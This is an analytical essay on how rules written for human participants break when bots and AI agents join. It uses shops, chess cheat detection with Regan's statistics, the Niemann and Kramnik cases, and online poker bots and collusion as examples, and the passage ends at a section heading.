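# How rule systems written for human participants break when AI agents enter them

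## How written rules depend on facts about human players

A rule system is a set of written rules together with the body that writes and enforces them, such as a chess federation and its tournament regulations, or a stock exchange and its trading rules. People built nearly all rule systems for other people, and many of the rules work only because people tire, act slowly, cannot be copied and dislike punishment. The drafters seldom wrote these facts down because they had only human participants to consider. When software takes part, the facts can stop being true while the text of the rules stays the same. This problem has arisen in chess, online poker, video games, financial markets, online shops and academic conferences, first with fairly simple programs and more recently with AI agents.

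A written rule can depend on unstated assumptions, which are facts about participants that the rule needs in order to work but that its text leaves out. Suppose a shop has forty kettles at half price and a sign with the words "one per customer". The owner wants about forty households to get a kettle. The sign achieves this in the shop because the cashier can see who is a customer. A shopper who wants a second kettle has to queue again, which takes ten minutes, and by the third trip the cashier recognizes them. Now the owner moves the sale to a website and keeps the wording. A customer there is an account, which needs only an email address, so a program can open forty accounts and buy all the kettles in seconds. The rule no longer works because it depended on customers being few, slow and easy to tell apart.

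The shop owner is the organiser, meaning whoever writes and enforces the rules. The program that opened the accounts is a bot, a term for any program that acts through an account or interface meant for a person, whether or not it uses AI. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or submitting, towards a goal someone has set, with little step-by-step direction. Its principal is the person or company it acts for. An agent that shops through its principal's account is therefore also a bot. Researchers define "agent" differently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, requires a loop in which a language model plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) also counts ordinary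 consumer chatbots as agents, because most can now search the web.

### Five assumptions

Some rules assume limited skill. A radio station offers a prize to any caller who can name ten songs from one-second clips, and budgets for one winner a month because hardly anyone can do it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that law as a whole depends on a similar fact. In the chapter *Laws and Morals* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he gave great weight to what he called approximate equality, meaning that nobody is powerful enough to dominate everyone else for long, since even the strongest person has to sleep. Hart was writing about violence, but his reasoning that light rules are enough among rough equals also applies to skill. He contrasted this with international relations, where great differences in strength between states had made organised sanctions impossible.

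A rule's dependence on human effort is easier to overlook. A planning office that accepts objections from any resident needs no cap on letters, because a good letter takes an evening to write. People submit more when submitting takes less effort, with or without AI. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for requesting city services that led to a 33 per cent increase in reports. They also collected 84 recent surges in demand for government services that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. In almost all of them, language models generated the text and people did the remaining steps by hand. Because the collection includes only cases where someone had already named AI as a cause, it can't show how much of any surge AI produced. The Boston figure is better evidence that effort had been limiting demand.

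A bank that reviews unusual transfers every morning assumes human speed, since a customer can do only so much overnight. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) argues that manual checks and periodic reviews cannot keep pace with agents, though it offers no measurements. At the bank, an agent could complete a long series of transfers overnight, before the morning review could stop any of them.

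A club that gives each member one vote assumes that each member is a separate person. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, point out that human institutions suit participants who each persist as one person and who must learn skills because they cannot copy them. The owner of a software agent can copy its skill without copying the account or contractual history attached to it. One actor can also pose as many, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human principals, or roughly ninety agents per person. Separateness also matters for judgement. Three referees are better than one partly because they make different mistakes. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) notes that AI agents can reproduce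 shared systematic errors. Three copies of one model may therefore provide only one independent opinion.

The last assumption is that someone intends each act and that the organiser can hold that person to account. A library relies on this when it fines late borrowers, and so does any form on which applicants declare that they have not knowingly given false information. If an agent fills in the form and its principal never reads it, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. Hart saw punishment mainly as a guarantee to willing participants that the unwilling won't exploit them, rather than as the normal motive for obeying rules. On that view, honest people also lose some protection when an organiser can't reach the culprit. Lawyers have begun to propose ways of assigning liability for what agents do.

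### Hart, Lessig and Ostrom

The standard example of applying a rule to something new comes from Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. A rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Deduction from the words cannot settle these cases, so someone has to decide them and take responsibility for the decision.

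The purpose of a rule often doesn't settle such cases either, as Hart explained in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, another chapter of *The Concept of Law*. People who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't fully settled their own aim. The drafters of the park rule preferred quiet to cars, but they never chose between quiet and letting a child drive an electric toy car, because the question had not come up.

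Lon Fuller argued in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), his reply to Hart, that a rule's words can give an odd result even in core cases, not just in the penumbra. Schauer (2008) recounts Fuller's counterexample, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it's hard to believe that the rule against vehicles exists to keep out memorials. Fuller's point matters for software at least as much as Hart's, since a bot's purchase may fit the words of a rule perfectly and still defeat its purpose.

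Late in the 1958 article, Hart came close to the idea of an unstated assumption. He imagined, as a philosophical fantasy, that people had shells like giant land crabs and could extract food from the air. Rules against violence and theft would then no longer be necessary in the way they are now. Hart added that legal and social life also depends on the contingent fact that people do not change shape too quickly for others to recognise them as the same individual. Website accounts routinely lack this persistent identity.

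In *The Law of the Horse* (1999), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig applied similar reasoning to the early internet. He named four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and "architecture", meaning the physical world or, online, the software. Laws against selling pornography to children work in shops because children can't easily hide their age. They are harder to enforce online, where a website receives identical requests from adults and children. Lessig concluded that when a feature of the environment changes, lawmakers can adapt the law or try to change the environment back, for instance by requiring proof of age. Being human used to be as obvious as age is in a shop. Organisers facing bots have the same two options as Lessig's lawmakers.

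Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2009, studied how communities share resources such as forests and pastures. She sorted rules by the part of an interaction they govern. Her types include boundary rules, which settle who may enter, choice rules, which settle what participants may do, and payoff rules, which settle who gets what. Sorting rules this way helps to locate where a system breaks. "One per customer" looks like a choice rule, but the website's fault lay in its boundary rule, which let anyone with an email address become a customer. If the limit had been two kettles and the owner had cut it to one, the bot would have opened twice as many accounts. Schmitz and colleagues give a real example of a similar mismatch, in which a rate limit, which caps how many times one participant may act in a period, is unlikely to help an office whose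 problem is that each submission has become longer and more complex.

### Three kinds of failure

Suppose the website's terms forbid second accounts, and a reseller's bot opens forty accounts under forty names. This breaks the rule, but the owner doesn't notice because the accounts appear to belong to forty different customers.

Suppose instead that five thousand real people each have an agent watching for bargains. Within two seconds of the sale opening, forty of the agents buy one kettle each, for forty different households. Everyone has obeyed the rule, but if the owner ran the sale to attract people who would look around and buy other things, the sale has failed. Human litigants can cause a similar problem in court. Schmitz and colleagues mention "vexatious litigants", who overwhelm courts by filing large numbers of meritless claims, each of which the law allows.

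Or suppose that one agent serves a house of four students and orders four kettles through one account. The customer might be the account, the agent or each student, and the wording leaves open which. Better technical records wouldn't help, as a small simulation by Gurney and Morstatter demonstrates. They took sixteen providers of route planning, made one exact copy of each provider's planner, and ran 64 tasks for eight clients under three sets of rules:

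- Each copy counted as a new supplier, which owned its skill and earned the payment.
- The copy added no participant, and the original owner licensed it out and collected the payment.
- Each copy became a successor that shared duties with its source.

The routes, results and completion times were identical in all three runs, but the number of economic participants was 40, 24 and 40. Every task succeeded, so the simulation doesn't show which rules would work best when something goes wrong. It does show that nobody can work out the number of participants from the technical log, so an organiser has to choose how to count them.

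These failures need different repairs. Better detection would help against the forty false accounts. It would not help with the bargain-hunters, where the owner must either change the rule or accept the result. It could help with the students only after the owner decides what counts as a customer.

In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the state, covered wiretaps that police had placed without entering anyone's property. Lessig (1996) describes the two answers in *Reading the Constitution in Cyberspace*. Chief Justice Taft held that the amendment protected against trespass and that wiretapping was not trespass. Justice Brandeis replied that the drafters had guarded only against trespass because, in their time, the state had no other effective way to invade private life.

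Before the ruling, the wording left open whether the amendment applied. Taft's opinion settled that it did not, and until the Court reversed itself in 1967, the police could obey the amendment while, on Brandeis's view, its purpose failed. If Brandeis had won, the same wiretap without a warrant would have been a breach that the people on the line had little chance of noticing. The distinction between the three kinds therefore holds, but which kind a case belongs to depends on how someone with authority reads the rule. An organiser who announces that agents are not customers settles an open question, but may also create a rule that people break without being noticed.

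### Ordinary cheating and what software changes

People cheated long before they had software to help them. Shoppers go through the queue twice, and sellers pay teams of people to write fake reviews. These cheats break a rule, but the facts about people that the rule depends on still hold. A human cheat gets tired, can be in only one place at a time, needs talent or a talented accomplice, and has a reputation to lose. These limits keep cheats rare enough for an organiser to deal with them one at a time, as courts have done with vexatious litigants.

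Two of the three failures involve no cheating, since the bargain-hunters and the students did nothing wrong. Only the hidden breach resembles ordinary cheating, and its effects depend on the method. If the method takes almost no effort, it attracts people with little to gain. If anyone can copy it, one person's trick is soon available to everybody. And if the output is as good as honest work, the organiser can no longer use quality as a sign of effort or ability. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) describes the result in science, where publication stops being a reliable signal once the effort of producing plausible but unreproducible work falls faster than the effort of checking it.

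A rule that relies on effort to limit submissions depends on how much effort each one takes, so a difference of degree can break it. Claims-management companies have long reduced that effort by using templates to send in compensation claims in bulk, and AI agents can reduce it further. When an objection letter takes seconds to write instead of an evening, the planning office loses the limit that kept its post manageable, even if every letter comes from a real resident.

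An organiser who can't see the breaches usually turns to a detector, a statistical test or program that estimates whether software produced a move, text or action. Detectors make mistakes, including false positives, in which they flag an innocent participant. The strength of a flag as evidence depends on the base rate, the share of all participants who break the rule. In a tournament where nearly everyone is honest, most of the flagged players may be innocent even if the detector rarely errs, because it tests many honest players and only a few cheats. A flag from the same detector would be strong evidence in a tournament where most players cheat. An organiser therefore needs some idea of how common cheating is before acting on a flag, but nobody knows the rate when the breaches are hidden.

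## Telling a chess player's moves from an engine's

Tournament rules forbid chess players to take advice during a game. For most of chess history this rule needed little policing, because good advice was hard to get. A club player who wanted help needed a stronger player in the room who was willing to cheat and could signal a move without the arbiter (the referee) noticing. A world champion had no stronger player to ask. Arbiters could therefore assume that players chose their own moves.

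Chess engines are programs that calculate strong moves. Quillette's *The Chess Cheating Epidemic* (2025) points out that anyone can now download a free phone app that beats every grandmaster. The rule against taking advice still covers consulting an engine, but an engine's move looks exactly like a player's, and almost every spectator and competitor owns a device that can run an engine.

### Phones in the tournament hall

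FIDE, the International Chess Federation, polices engine use mainly by keeping devices away from the board. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) define cheating as deliberately using an electronic device, or any other source of information or advice, during a game. They also make it an offence to bring a phone, smart glasses, a watch or even a pen or wallet into the playing hall, or to refuse a search. The ban on possession is much easier to enforce than the ban on use, because an arbiter can't see where a move came from but can find a phone, and nobody then has to prove what the phone was for.

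Officials at the 2025 World Cup in Goa scanned even the reigning world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, as Nair (2025) reported in *FIDE World Cup 2025*. An opinion article from World Chess, a company that runs an online playing site, dismisses such scanners as "the appearance of security". It argues that hardly anyone could cheat in a room full of cameras and arbiters, while amateurs cheat at home all the time. The article is right about amateurs, but its claim about the playing hall is harder to judge, since the searches may be one reason why cheating there is rare.

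FIDE also has a procedure for suspicions. Anyone with a FIDE identity number can file a written complaint. A panel of up to three members of the Fair Play Commission investigates in confidence, and the commission then votes on whether to send the case to a separate Ethics and Disciplinary Commission for judgement. A complaint that rests only on somebody having played better than their rating counts as manifestly unfounded. (A rating is a number that rises with wins and falls with losses. The best players in the world are near 2800.)

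Little of this works for online games. The players are at home, and the computer they play on can run an engine, so banning devices would make play impossible. For its official online events, FIDE can require a camera, a shared screen and a microphone. Playing without one of these is a technical violation, but FIDE does not treat that alone as a sign of cheating, which would be unfair because connections can fail for innocent reasons. Most online games are outside FIDE's control because they take place on private platforms. The largest of these, Chess.com, can close accounts at its sole discretion under its *Fair Play Policy*.

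### Kenneth Regan's method

An organiser who can't search the room can still examine the moves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the only statistical method that FIDE's 2024 regulations approve for judging them. It relies on the fact that people often disagree with engines, at a rate that depends on how well they play. *Arbiters Corner April 2025* (Regan, 2025), an explanation for arbiters, says a player rated 1400 is expected to choose the engine's top-ranked move about 39 per cent of the time, rising to 50 per cent for a player rated near 2100 and about 61 per cent for one rated 2800.

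For a player rated 2100, matching the engine's move is like tossing a fair coin. In 100 moves the player should match about 50 times, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a chance swing) of 5. The z-score is the gap between the actual and expected number of matches, divided by the standard deviation. If the player matches 65 times, z is (65 − 50) / 5 = 3. An honest player matches at least that often in 0.135 per cent of such samples, or one in 741.

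Regan uses a version of this coin-tossing scale to screen whole tournaments. The screening counts matches and also measures how much value a player's other moves lost, in hundredths of a pawn. By default it takes every move from turn 9 to turn 60, so that an accuser can't pick out the ten moves that look worst. It compares players only with broad averages, though, and Regan does not accept it as grounds for a verdict. For that there is a slower test, which Regan (2022) set out in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*:

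1. The player's rating supplies three numbers, which stand for strategic judgement, consistency in tactically dangerous positions and something close to depth of thought.
2. From these numbers, the model gives each legal move in each position a probability. Regan compares this to painting the moves on a thousand-sided die, with more faces for the likelier ones.
3. The probabilities add up to the number of matches, and the amount of error, that one would expect from an honest player of that rating in those very positions.
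4. Three comparisons with the actual games follow. They cover how often the player chose the engine's top move, how often the player chose a move of equal value to it, and how much value the player's errors lost. Each yields a z-score, and the model combines the three.
5. Regan lowers the scores by 10 to 15 per cent because moves in the same game are not fully independent of one another.

Regan tested whether honest players' scores follow the bell curve by running millions of trials on artificial players assembled from real games. The full test most often gives a milder result than the screening, because the positions turn out to have been easier than average. ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?* describes a similar early case, in which an accuser counted the engine matches correctly but included many forced moves. Without those moves, the player's agreement with the engine was quite normal.

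The coin-tossing version also shows how much cheating such a test can miss. Suppose the 2100 player matches the engine 61 times in 100, as the best players in the world do. That is a z-score of only 2.2, which about one honest player in 70 would reach by luck. Over 400 moves, or roughly sixteen games, the same rate of agreement gives a z-score of 4.4. Regan's full test uses more information and does better, but it also needs many moves. One move can decide a game between strong players, yet somebody who consults an engine once a game adds at most four matches to a sample of 100 moves from four games, which raises z by 0.8.

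### How many flagged players are innocent

A z-score measures how rarely an honest player would do so well. It is tempting to read it as the chance that the player is honest, but that depends on the base rate. Suppose an organiser tests 100,000 players and flags everyone with a z-score of 3 or more. If all of them are honest, the test still flags about 135. Now suppose that some cheat and that the test catches half of those who do:

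| Share who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest players flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 134 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 135 | 73% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 135 | 96% |

Regan estimates that about one player in 10,000 cheats in person, perhaps as many as one in 5,000, and that 1 to 2 per cent cheat online. A z-score of 3 would therefore be fairly strong evidence of cheating online but almost useless as evidence in a tournament hall. The strength of a positive result depends in the same way on how common the behaviour is for any detector, including those for AI-written text.

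As a shortcut, Regan divides the odds against a lucky score by the odds against cheating. A z-score of 4 occurs about once in 30,000 honest performances. In-person play has odds of 10,000 to 1 against cheating, so that score leaves odds of only 3 to 1 that the player cheated, which should not be enough to end a career. Online, where the odds against cheating are 100 to 1, the same score leaves odds of 300 to 1 that the player cheated.

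When there is no other evidence, FIDE presumes cheating in person above a z-score of 5.00, which honest players reach in about one in 3.5 million performances. Online, the threshold is 4.25, which they reach in about one in 100,000. FIDE estimates that a score above the online threshold means odds of about 1,000 to 1 against honest play. Once FIDE opens proceedings, the player has to show innocence. It isn't obvious how an honest player could do this when the evidence against them is the quality of their own moves.

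The shortcut leaves out how many cheats the test catches. Regan considers 30,000 online players, of whom 600 cheat and one is an honest player who scores above 4 by luck. He puts the odds that a flagged player cheated at 600 to 1. If the test catches only a tenth of the cheats, it flags 60 of them, and the odds would seem to fall to 60 to 1. Regan answers that such a test would also be ten times less likely to flag the honest player. That would be true if something made the test less sensitive for everyone. But one reason a test misses cheats is that they cheat sparingly, and that doesn't lower an honest player's score. The estimate of 1,000 to 1 therefore looks too high, perhaps by a factor of two and perhaps by ten.

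Testing more performances also means more honest players will get high scores by chance. Regan counts nearly 100,000 individual performances a year in FIDE's prize events. At that rate, about three honest players a year would exceed a z-score of 4 by chance, but only one every 35 years would exceed 5. In 2023 the screening found a score equivalent to z = 5 from a player rated in the 1400s, who had won only 4 points out of 9.

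Physical evidence allows FIDE to act on much weaker statistics. If there is other evidence against a player, FIDE will accept a z-score of 2.50 in support, although one honest performance in 161 reaches it. A phone in a player's pocket justifies the lower threshold because so few honest players have one there. If arbiters caught 1,000 players with phones and half of them were cheating, the test would flag about three of the 500 honest players. If it also flagged half the cheats, or 250 players, only about 1 per cent of those flagged would be innocent.

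But the extra fact has to be relevant to cheating. Regan contrasts the phone with a pair of green sneakers, which may be just as rare at the board but have nothing to do with engines. An investigator who looks hard enough will find something unusual about everyone. A heavy sweater in hot June weather is a more awkward example, from a real case in which the z-score was at first 3.29. Perhaps ten players a year dress like that, so one of them would get a score that high by luck about once in 200 years. Regan calculates that if investigators kept a list of ten such oddities, they would wrong somebody every 20 years.

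### Chess.com's figures

Base rates are the weak point here, because Regan estimated his from experience. Chess.com's Fair Play Team (2024) tried to measure one in *Estimating Cheating Rates in Titled Tuesday*. Titled Tuesday is a regular online prize event for players with chess titles such as grandmaster. The team looked at results instead of moves. It trained a model to predict wins, draws and losses from ratings and a few other facts, then simulated each event thousands of times to find a range that should contain each player's score at least 95 per cent of the time. The team called anyone who scored above their range an overperformer.

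Some honest players will overperform, so the team counted only the surplus over the number its simulations predicted. In one event in July 2023, 8 of the 438 players overperformed, against a predicted 5. The surplus of 3 gives an estimated cheating rate of 0.68 per cent. A single event is weak evidence, since 17 per cent of the simulations produced 8 or more overperformers with no cheating. Across events from November 2020 to March 2024, the estimate was below 2 per cent in 99 per cent of events and zero or less in more than a third.

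The team then compared overperformance with its own decisions to close accounts. In the year to March 2024, 674 players overperformed at least once, and Chess.com eventually closed the accounts of 3.6 per cent of them (about 24 people) for cheating in Titled Tuesday. It also closed the accounts of 0.7 per cent (about 26) of the 3,666 players who never overperformed. An organiser who looked only at unusual results would have missed roughly half of the cheats Chess.com caught, and would have suspected some 650 other players.

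Both figures leave out cheats who were never caught. The method is also likely to overlook habitual cheats, because the model takes a player's Chess.com rating as given. Using an engine for months inflates that rating, so high scores no longer stand out. The team found that its estimates rose when it pooled 10 or 20 events, which may mean that some players cheat only occasionally. *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions*, an analysis on Regan's website, avoids the problem with ratings by using formulas trained on in-person games from 2019 and on FIDE ratings. It too found no sign of large-scale cheating, though it needed adjustments for the faster games and for young players whose official ratings had not changed during the pandemic.

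Across the whole site, Chess.com closed about 152,000 accounts for cheating in January 2026, or 0.52 per cent of active users, up from 0.48 per cent in December (*Fair Play Update*, 2026). It closed 130,217 in March (*From Chess.com Open To Opening Repertoires, Everything's Open*, 2026) and 163,856 in May (*Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com*, 2026). Only 18 of the March accounts and 20 of the May accounts belonged to titled players. Earlier, when Chess.com was closing a little over 100,000 accounts a month, the share was 0.3 per cent of monthly active users (TarjeiJS, *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*). More cheating or better detection could explain the rise.

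It is also impossible to work out how many of those players were innocent. Chess.com has not published the details of its detection methods. *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* reports that the site reviewed about 28,000 appeals between January and March 2025 and granted 0.2 per cent of them, or about 56. This could mean that its detectors almost never err, but it could equally mean that innocent players have little evidence to offer. Chess.com also judges these appeals against its own decisions.

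### Niemann and Kramnik

In September 2022, world champion Magnus Carlsen lost to 19-year-old Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup, an in-person tournament in St. Louis, and withdrew from the event. Carlsen gave no reason at first, posting only a clip of a football manager hinting that speaking out would bring trouble. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Cheating Scandal Rocking the Chess World* recounts that within days Niemann admitted cheating online at 12 and 16. Chess.com then concluded that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some for prize money, according to Front Office Sports' *Report Alleges Chess Grandmaster Cheated in Over 100 Games*. The site banned Niemann and withdrew his invitation to a championship with a million-dollar prize fund. Niemann sued for $100 million, as Oxera's *Computer move?* describes.

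Nobody has proved that Niemann cheated in the game against Carlsen. His history of cheating online matters because a known online cheat is surely more likely than the average player to cheat in person, but nobody has measured how much more likely. If such a player had a z-score of 4, the odds of cheating would be 3 to 1 using the base rate for in-person play and 300 to 1 using the rate for online play. People could therefore have disagreed about Niemann even if they agreed on every move and calculation.

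Secrecy made this worse. US Chess (2023) noted that rumours about Niemann's online play had circulated for years, but the public knew nothing of the earlier bans. Chess.com used to keep most closures of titled players' accounts private. In 2024 it announced that it would publicly mark the accounts of players who cheat in prize events (TarjeiJS, *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday*).

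In September 2023 Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, began posting statistics about named online players, relying on winning streaks, accuracy scores and performance ratings. In May 2024 he published a list of twelve leading players under the heading "2024 all Cheating Tuesdays". FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025*, the disciplinary decision of 3 July 2026, records the experts' findings. David Smerdon, a grandmaster, applied Kramnik's own settings to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found streaks of the length that chance would produce. Regan found no evidence of cheating in the Titled Tuesday games of Hikaru Nakamura and Daniel Naroditsky, two of the players under suspicion. Among people who play thousands of games, some will have long streaks by chance, just as a large enough set of tournaments will produce a z-score of 4.

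The suspicions did serious harm. David Navara, a Czech grandmaster, told FIDE of sleeplessness, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and he lost 68 rating points. Friends of Naroditsky, who died in October 2025, said he had been consumed by worry over proving his innocence. FIDE's investigators mentioned his death for context and did not claim that the accusations had caused it. Kramnik denied having accused or bullied anyone. He said that his posts gave accurate statistics and asked for an investigation, and that FIDE and Chess.com had ignored his repeated offers to cooperate.

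All three members of the disciplinary chamber found Kramnik guilty of bullying and of failing as a role model. A majority also found six other breaches, including reckless accusations of cheating, and acquitted Kramnik of three charges. Kramnik had never fully disclosed the method, so the experts could not completely refute it, and the chamber did not decide that it was wrong. But under FIDE's code, an accusation without adequate grounds is an offence even if it is true. The chairman, Khaled Arfa, dissented on most of the contested charges, arguing that publishing statistics is not the same as making an accusation and that other top players had expressed similar doubts about Titled Tuesday.

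Kramnik received a two-year ban, with the second year suspended, and twelve months of unpaid service to chess. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a fine of €25,000. The majority's view of accusations seems better, because a player whom a world champion lists under "Cheating Tuesdays" cannot clear their name. But FIDE opened the case more than two years after the posts began, and the chamber itself suspected that Naroditsky's death had prompted it.

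### Cameras and faces

For several years Chess.com supervised some players in prize events over Zoom. Staff could not watch hundreds of people this way, so they concentrated on players who were doing unusually well. In September 2025 the site began requiring everyone in Titled Tuesday and most other prize events to use its own program, Proctor. *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events* (Korley, 2025) explains that the program gives staff video from front and back cameras, sound from the room, a view of the player's desktop and a list of running applications. Chess.com can now supervise players at home much as it could in a tournament hall, so it no longer has to infer engine use from the moves alone.

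In the first months, Chess.com closed six accounts for violations it saw through Proctor, mostly impersonation or help from a person nearby, with video evidence each time. Closures in prize events fell by half, and seven of the remaining closures came from events without Proctor. Chess.com is reporting on its own product, and closures could also have fallen because some cheats learned to avoid the cameras. Still, Korley reports that the suspicious runs of results that used to need long investigations have nearly vanished, which fits a drop in cheating better than a drop in detection.

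Proctor covers a tiny part of online chess. Titled Tuesday has a little over 400 players, while Chess.com averaged 9.7 million daily users in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Board Report* (2026). Few of them would accept two cameras for a casual game. If Chess.com tested each of them once against FIDE's online threshold, it would flag about 100 honest people.

Timur Turlov, a Kazakh businessman, proposed a lighter check in September 2026 while running for president of FIDE. He said in a candidates' debate that cheap biometric identification could ensure that "a single person will have a single account" in competitive chess. He explained, "It's face recognition", as quoted in World Chess' *Turlov Wants Facial Recognition And AI In FIDE War On Chess Cheating*. For professionals, FIDE could compare the face with a picture on file. Turlov also wanted FIDE to invest in an AI system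 for detecting cheats. The idea was not among his campaign's five published pillars, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kazakh billionaire Turlov bids for presidency of World Chess Federation*. Turlov won the election on 26 September by 110 votes to 85, Домчев (2026) reported in *Представитель Казахстана Турлов стал новым президентом ФИДЕ*.

Face recognition would help with another of the five assumptions, that participants are separate persons. It could make bans more effective by stopping banned players from returning under new names, and it could stop a grandmaster from playing on a friend's account. It would not stop a player who passes the check and then consults an engine on a phone.

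## Bots, outside help and shared information in online poker

Chess players can see the whole board, so a chess cheat needs help judging the position, but a poker cheat can also profit from seeing more cards. In Texas hold'em, the usual online game, each player gets two private cards, called hole cards, and all players share up to five face-up cards. Players bet in rounds, and the pot goes to the best five-card hand, or to the last player left if everyone else folds (gives up their hand).

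Card rooms have long had a rule of one player to a hand, meaning that each player decides alone, and online sites have adopted it. Patrickson, in *AI Poker Bots*, quotes GGPoker's terms: "Any decision made at the poker table must be made solely by you". This rule forbids bots, which play without a person. It also forbids real-time assistance, in which a person clicks the buttons but follows a chart or a solver (a program that calculates near-optimal play). Players may study with a solver between sessions.

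The rule depends on opponents being separate people who can't see each other's cards. A casino dealer can check this by looking round the table. Longreads' *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (2024) describes how online players usually appear under a pseudonym and a cartoon avatar. One operator can therefore occupy several seats without anyone noticing.

An operator with three accounts at the same table can see all three hands. Suppose one account holds two hearts, the four shared cards include two more, and one card is still to come. A fifth heart would almost certainly win. Calling costs $22 and the pot already holds $100, so the call is profitable on average if the chance of winning is above 18 per cent (22 / 122). A player who saw only that account's hand and the shared cards would count 9 hearts among 46 unseen cards, a 19.6 per cent chance, and call. But the operator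 also sees that three of the four cards held by the other two accounts are hearts. That leaves 6 hearts among 42 unseen cards, a 14.3 per cent chance, so folding saves about $4.60 on average. Any player may fold at any time, so each account's play looks legal.

### Programs that beat professionals

A University of Alberta program called Polaris beat a team of professionals in 2008 at limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes. No-limit games are harder because a player can bet any amount. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at no-limit over 120,000 one-on-one hands in January 2017 (Fortune, 2019).

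*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes how Pluribus extended this to six players. The program learned which actions won money by playing against copies of itself, without examples of human play. It used the resulting strategy in the first betting round. In later rounds, according to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, it looked several moves ahead and considered different strategies its opponents might adopt.

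Carnegie Mellon University drew Pluribus's opponents from 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em* reports that Pluribus played five of them at a time for 10,000 hands and won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand. That is 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, the usual measure of a player's results. The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the stakes.

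Two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the copies won too. TechSpot notes that the copies couldn't collude because they could not communicate, but a bot operator has no reason to keep bots from communicating.

General-purpose language models are weaker at poker, though they have improved quickly. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 one-on-one hands against their company's superhuman program. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, about twice what a player would lose by folding every time. GPT-5.3, on its highest setting, lost 16. It still misread its own cards in about 2 per cent of hands and took over five minutes per hand, far too slow for an online table.

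In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) got better results without any training. Their fixed program describes the situation and looks up relevant advice from expert players, and the language model then chooses among the reasonable actions. With this help, GPT-5.5's loss to the same superhuman program fell from 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands to 5.7. Slumbot, the computer champion of 2018, had lost 19.4. An agent that loses slowly to a superhuman opponent might well beat casual players, but neither study tested that. Libratus needed more than 15 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour), whereas anyone with access to a leading model can run the code that Li and colleagues released.

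### Why winnings prove little

Luck makes it hard for a site to find bots by looking for accounts that win too much. Suppose a player's true win rate is 5 big blinds per 100 hands, which Provost and colleagues give as typical of strong professionals, and the standard deviation is 90 big blinds per 100 hands. After n blocks of 100 hands, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from the true rate) is 90 / √n. For a win rate of 5 to be two standard errors above zero, √n has to be 2 × 90 / 5 = 36, which takes 1,296 blocks, or about 130,000 hands.

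| Hands played | Standard error (big blinds per 100 hands) | Standard errors between 5 and zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| 50,000 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 129,600 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 500,000 | 1.3 | 3.9 |

At 70 hands an hour on one table, 130,000 hands would take about 1,850 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Even then, about half of such players would fall below the two-standard-error mark because of bad luck. One break-even player in 44 would be above it by chance, which would produce many false positives on a large site.

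*Poker Arena* (2026) compared seven leading language models over 1,000 hands, far too few to establish which would win the most money. Provost and colleagues reduced the problem with AIVAT, a scoring method that adjusts for luck and needs only a tenth as many hands. But a poker site could not identify a bot from even a precisely measured win rate, because human professionals also play well.

Sites look at behaviour as well as results because people, unlike bots, get tired, take breaks and play worse after a painful loss. TechRadar's *How to profit from online poker bots* describes how a player known as Trebek found three accounts that had nearly identical statistics and took no breaks. According to Patrickson, PokerStars reported in 2023 that its records of how players click had helped expose bots running without a person. Clicks are less useful for detecting real-time assistance because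 a person is doing the clicking. Better evidence is a long series of decisions that match a solver's, especially in rare situations that few people would have studied.

Sites can also connect accounts through shared devices or similar e-mail addresses, two of the signs that Kadar discusses in *7 Ways to Detect Fraud on Black Friday & Cyber Monday 2022*. Combining the results of connected accounts gives more information than examining each account alone. Twenty accounts that each win 5 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands are unremarkable individually, but their combined result is 2.5 standard errors above zero. However, couples share computers, and students of the same coach make the same unusual plays, so a link between accounts is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating.

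### The bot makers of Omsk

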